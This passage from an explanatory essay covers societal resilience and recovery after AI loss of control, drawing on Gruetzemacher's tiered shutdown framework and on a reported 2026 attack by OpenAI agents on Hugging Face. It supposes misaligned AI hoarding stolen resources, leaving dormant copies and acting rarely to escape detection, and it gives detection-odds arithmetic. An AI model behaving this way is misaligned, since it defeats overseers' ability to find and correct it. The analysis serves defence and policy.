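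The breach also supports the two researchers in one respect, because it succeeded through exposed credentials and weak barriers between machines, which are common security faults with standard fixes. Bengio and colleagues similarly found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They sort the measures into four groups and think people with very different expectations about AI could agree on three. These are protecting democratic institutions such as a free press, building technical knowledge in government, and practical steps such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group includes open models that anyone can download, wide access to AI for defenders, and several competing regulators. They concede that these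 measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend them, cautiously and with readiness to change course, because restricting AI to a few companies would create the same kind of single points of failure that Windows worms exploited in the early 2000s.

Downloadable models can help defenders, as one did at Hugging Face, but Bengio and colleagues report that they are also implicated in many cases of misuse. These models can spread across borders and nobody can recall them, so if one were misaligned, its developer could not switch it off.

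Events in 2026 have led other researchers to pay more attention to resilience without giving up on prevention. The 2025 Singapore Consensus covered three areas of research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough.

### Incidents that leave something behind

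If AI improves gradually, small failures should come before large ones, and people should learn from the small ones how to prevent the large ones. Computer security improved this way after the worms of the early 2000s. OpenAI's reports on the July breach are meant to help in the same way. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) urged all companies to rethink how they secure their agents. If one well-studied incident every ten years halved the yearly risk of an unrecoverable loss, a risk that began at 1 per cent would follow the 87 per cent row of the table.

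This assumes that society returns to its starting point after each incident, having learned from it. Many cyber incidents come close to that. Maersk rebuilt its network, and the worm gained nothing that helped it attack again. But an incident can also leave the attacker better off, as when Volt Typhoon kept its access to American networks for years. A misaligned AI might keep stolen money, passwords that nobody has changed, or copies of itself, and use them in the next incident.

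Suppose each year's incidents leave misaligned systems with another $1 million worth of money, access and computing power. Each year, defenders find and remove a share of what the systems already held, and the rest grows by 20 per cent because the systems put it to use.

| Share that defenders remove each year | Holdings after 10 years | Holdings after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
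| 30% | $5.2 million | $6.2 million |
| 10% | $14.5 million | $574 million |

If defenders remove more than a sixth of the holdings each year, the total stays under a fixed ceiling and incidents remain a recurring loss. If they remove less, the total grows without limit, even though each incident is small. With 10 per cent removed each year, the total would look much like a steady state for the first ten years, and people counting only the damage from each incident would see nothing wrong.

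The removal rate depends on noticing what an incident left behind, which is why Barak ranks detection above prevention. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, as saying that burglars stay away from a house because of its alarm, not its lock. An attacker needs only one success to get a model to answer a forbidden question, but has to avoid detection with every action to stay hidden. If each action carries a 0.1 per cent chance of discovery, an intruder has a 37 per cent chance of remaining hidden after 1,000 actions and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. The Hugging Face agents took about 17,600 recorded actions, so at that rate discovery was almost certain. Detection is much less effective against a system that rarely acts. At the same rate, a forgotten copy that takes ten actions a year would have a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed for a decade.

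Defenders who read a report on a failed attack learn what to fix, but an AI that reads the same report could learn how to improve its next attack, unless defenders change their methods faster than it can adapt. Publishing a software patch can help attackers in a similar way, by revealing the flaw it fixes.

### What recovery would require

Most AI safety plans stop at the point where a system escapes control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University considers what people could do afterwards. He separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Yampolskiy treats every loss of control over a superintelligence as irreversible. Gruetzemacher thinks preparation can move many cases from the impossible group to the costly one.

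He distinguishes accidents from adversaries. In an accident, AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market crash. Automatic cut-offs suit these cases, because the trouble usually ends once the systems are disconnected from one another. Stock exchanges halt trading and nuclear reactors shut themselves down on the same principle. An adversary would keep adapting, so officials would have to escalate step by step and keep each restriction in place until they were sure it was safe to lift.

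Responders would target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that an AI needs to operate. Gruetzemacher proposes three levels of response.

| Level | What responders would restrict | Harm from the response itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individual systems, up to one data centre | Small and local |
| 1 | Computing clusters, networks and robots | Severe economic damage and broken supply chains |
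| 2 | Electricity and production over a wide area | Loss of food, water and medical care, probably for billions of people |

As a rule of thumb, he suggests moving up a level when the incident would do about as much damage as the response. The rule works for losses people can measure as they happen. It is harder to apply to a system that has done little harm so far but might soon do something irreversible, since the visible damage would be close to zero when a shutdown would help most. Waiting for the damage to grow could mean acting too late, but responding to every suspicion would do damage through false alarms like those of November 2026.

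Containment only stops the damage from growing. Responders would have to neutralise the threat before lifting the restrictions. Otherwise, Gruetzemacher writes, they would be back where they were before containment. OpenAI lifted restrictions too soon on a small scale in July, when it resumed testing before it understood what its agents had been doing.

An adversarial AI would be much harder to neutralise, because it could leave dormant copies and wait for the restrictions to end. Responders could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would pay for either unless the damage was already close to existential. Another proposal is to send a second AI to hunt down the first, but he notes that it would probably need as much freedom as its target, so people would have to trust one powerful AI in order to remove another.

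Recovery would then mean restoring government, banking, supply chains and computer networks, often after damage caused by the response itself. Gruetzemacher would not count even a fast recovery as a success if it restored the electricity but left a few people or AI systems in permanent control, because society could no longer change course.

Preparation can reduce the harm. He suggests hardware that stops robots from working unless people regularly renew their permission, and a shut-off at every large power station that nobody can override through a network. These measures rely on physical limits that a superintelligence cannot get around by thinking. He also wants reserves of food and medicine, partly so that leaders would dare to order a shutdown. If such measures made half of the unrecoverable cases recoverable, a constant 1 per cent yearly risk of unrecoverable loss would fall to 0.5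 per cent, and the chance of avoiding such a loss for 50 years would rise from 61 to 78 per cent. He writes that no government has yet acted on the research into feeding people through a catastrophe.

The framework has large gaps, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges. It leaves out how people would detect and confirm a loss of control, and detection can be slow. OpenAI took eight days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The framework also barely covers international cooperation, without which a system could survive in any country that did not join the shutdown.

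It is also weakest where people lose control slowly. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture", in which companies and governments hand over one job after another to AI until nobody remembers how to do the work. There would be no attack to contain, and the AI systems might be doing exactly what their owners asked. The remedy is to keep enough people in practice to do the work by hand, as Maersk's staff could, but this is a yearly expense that a company's competitors can avoid.
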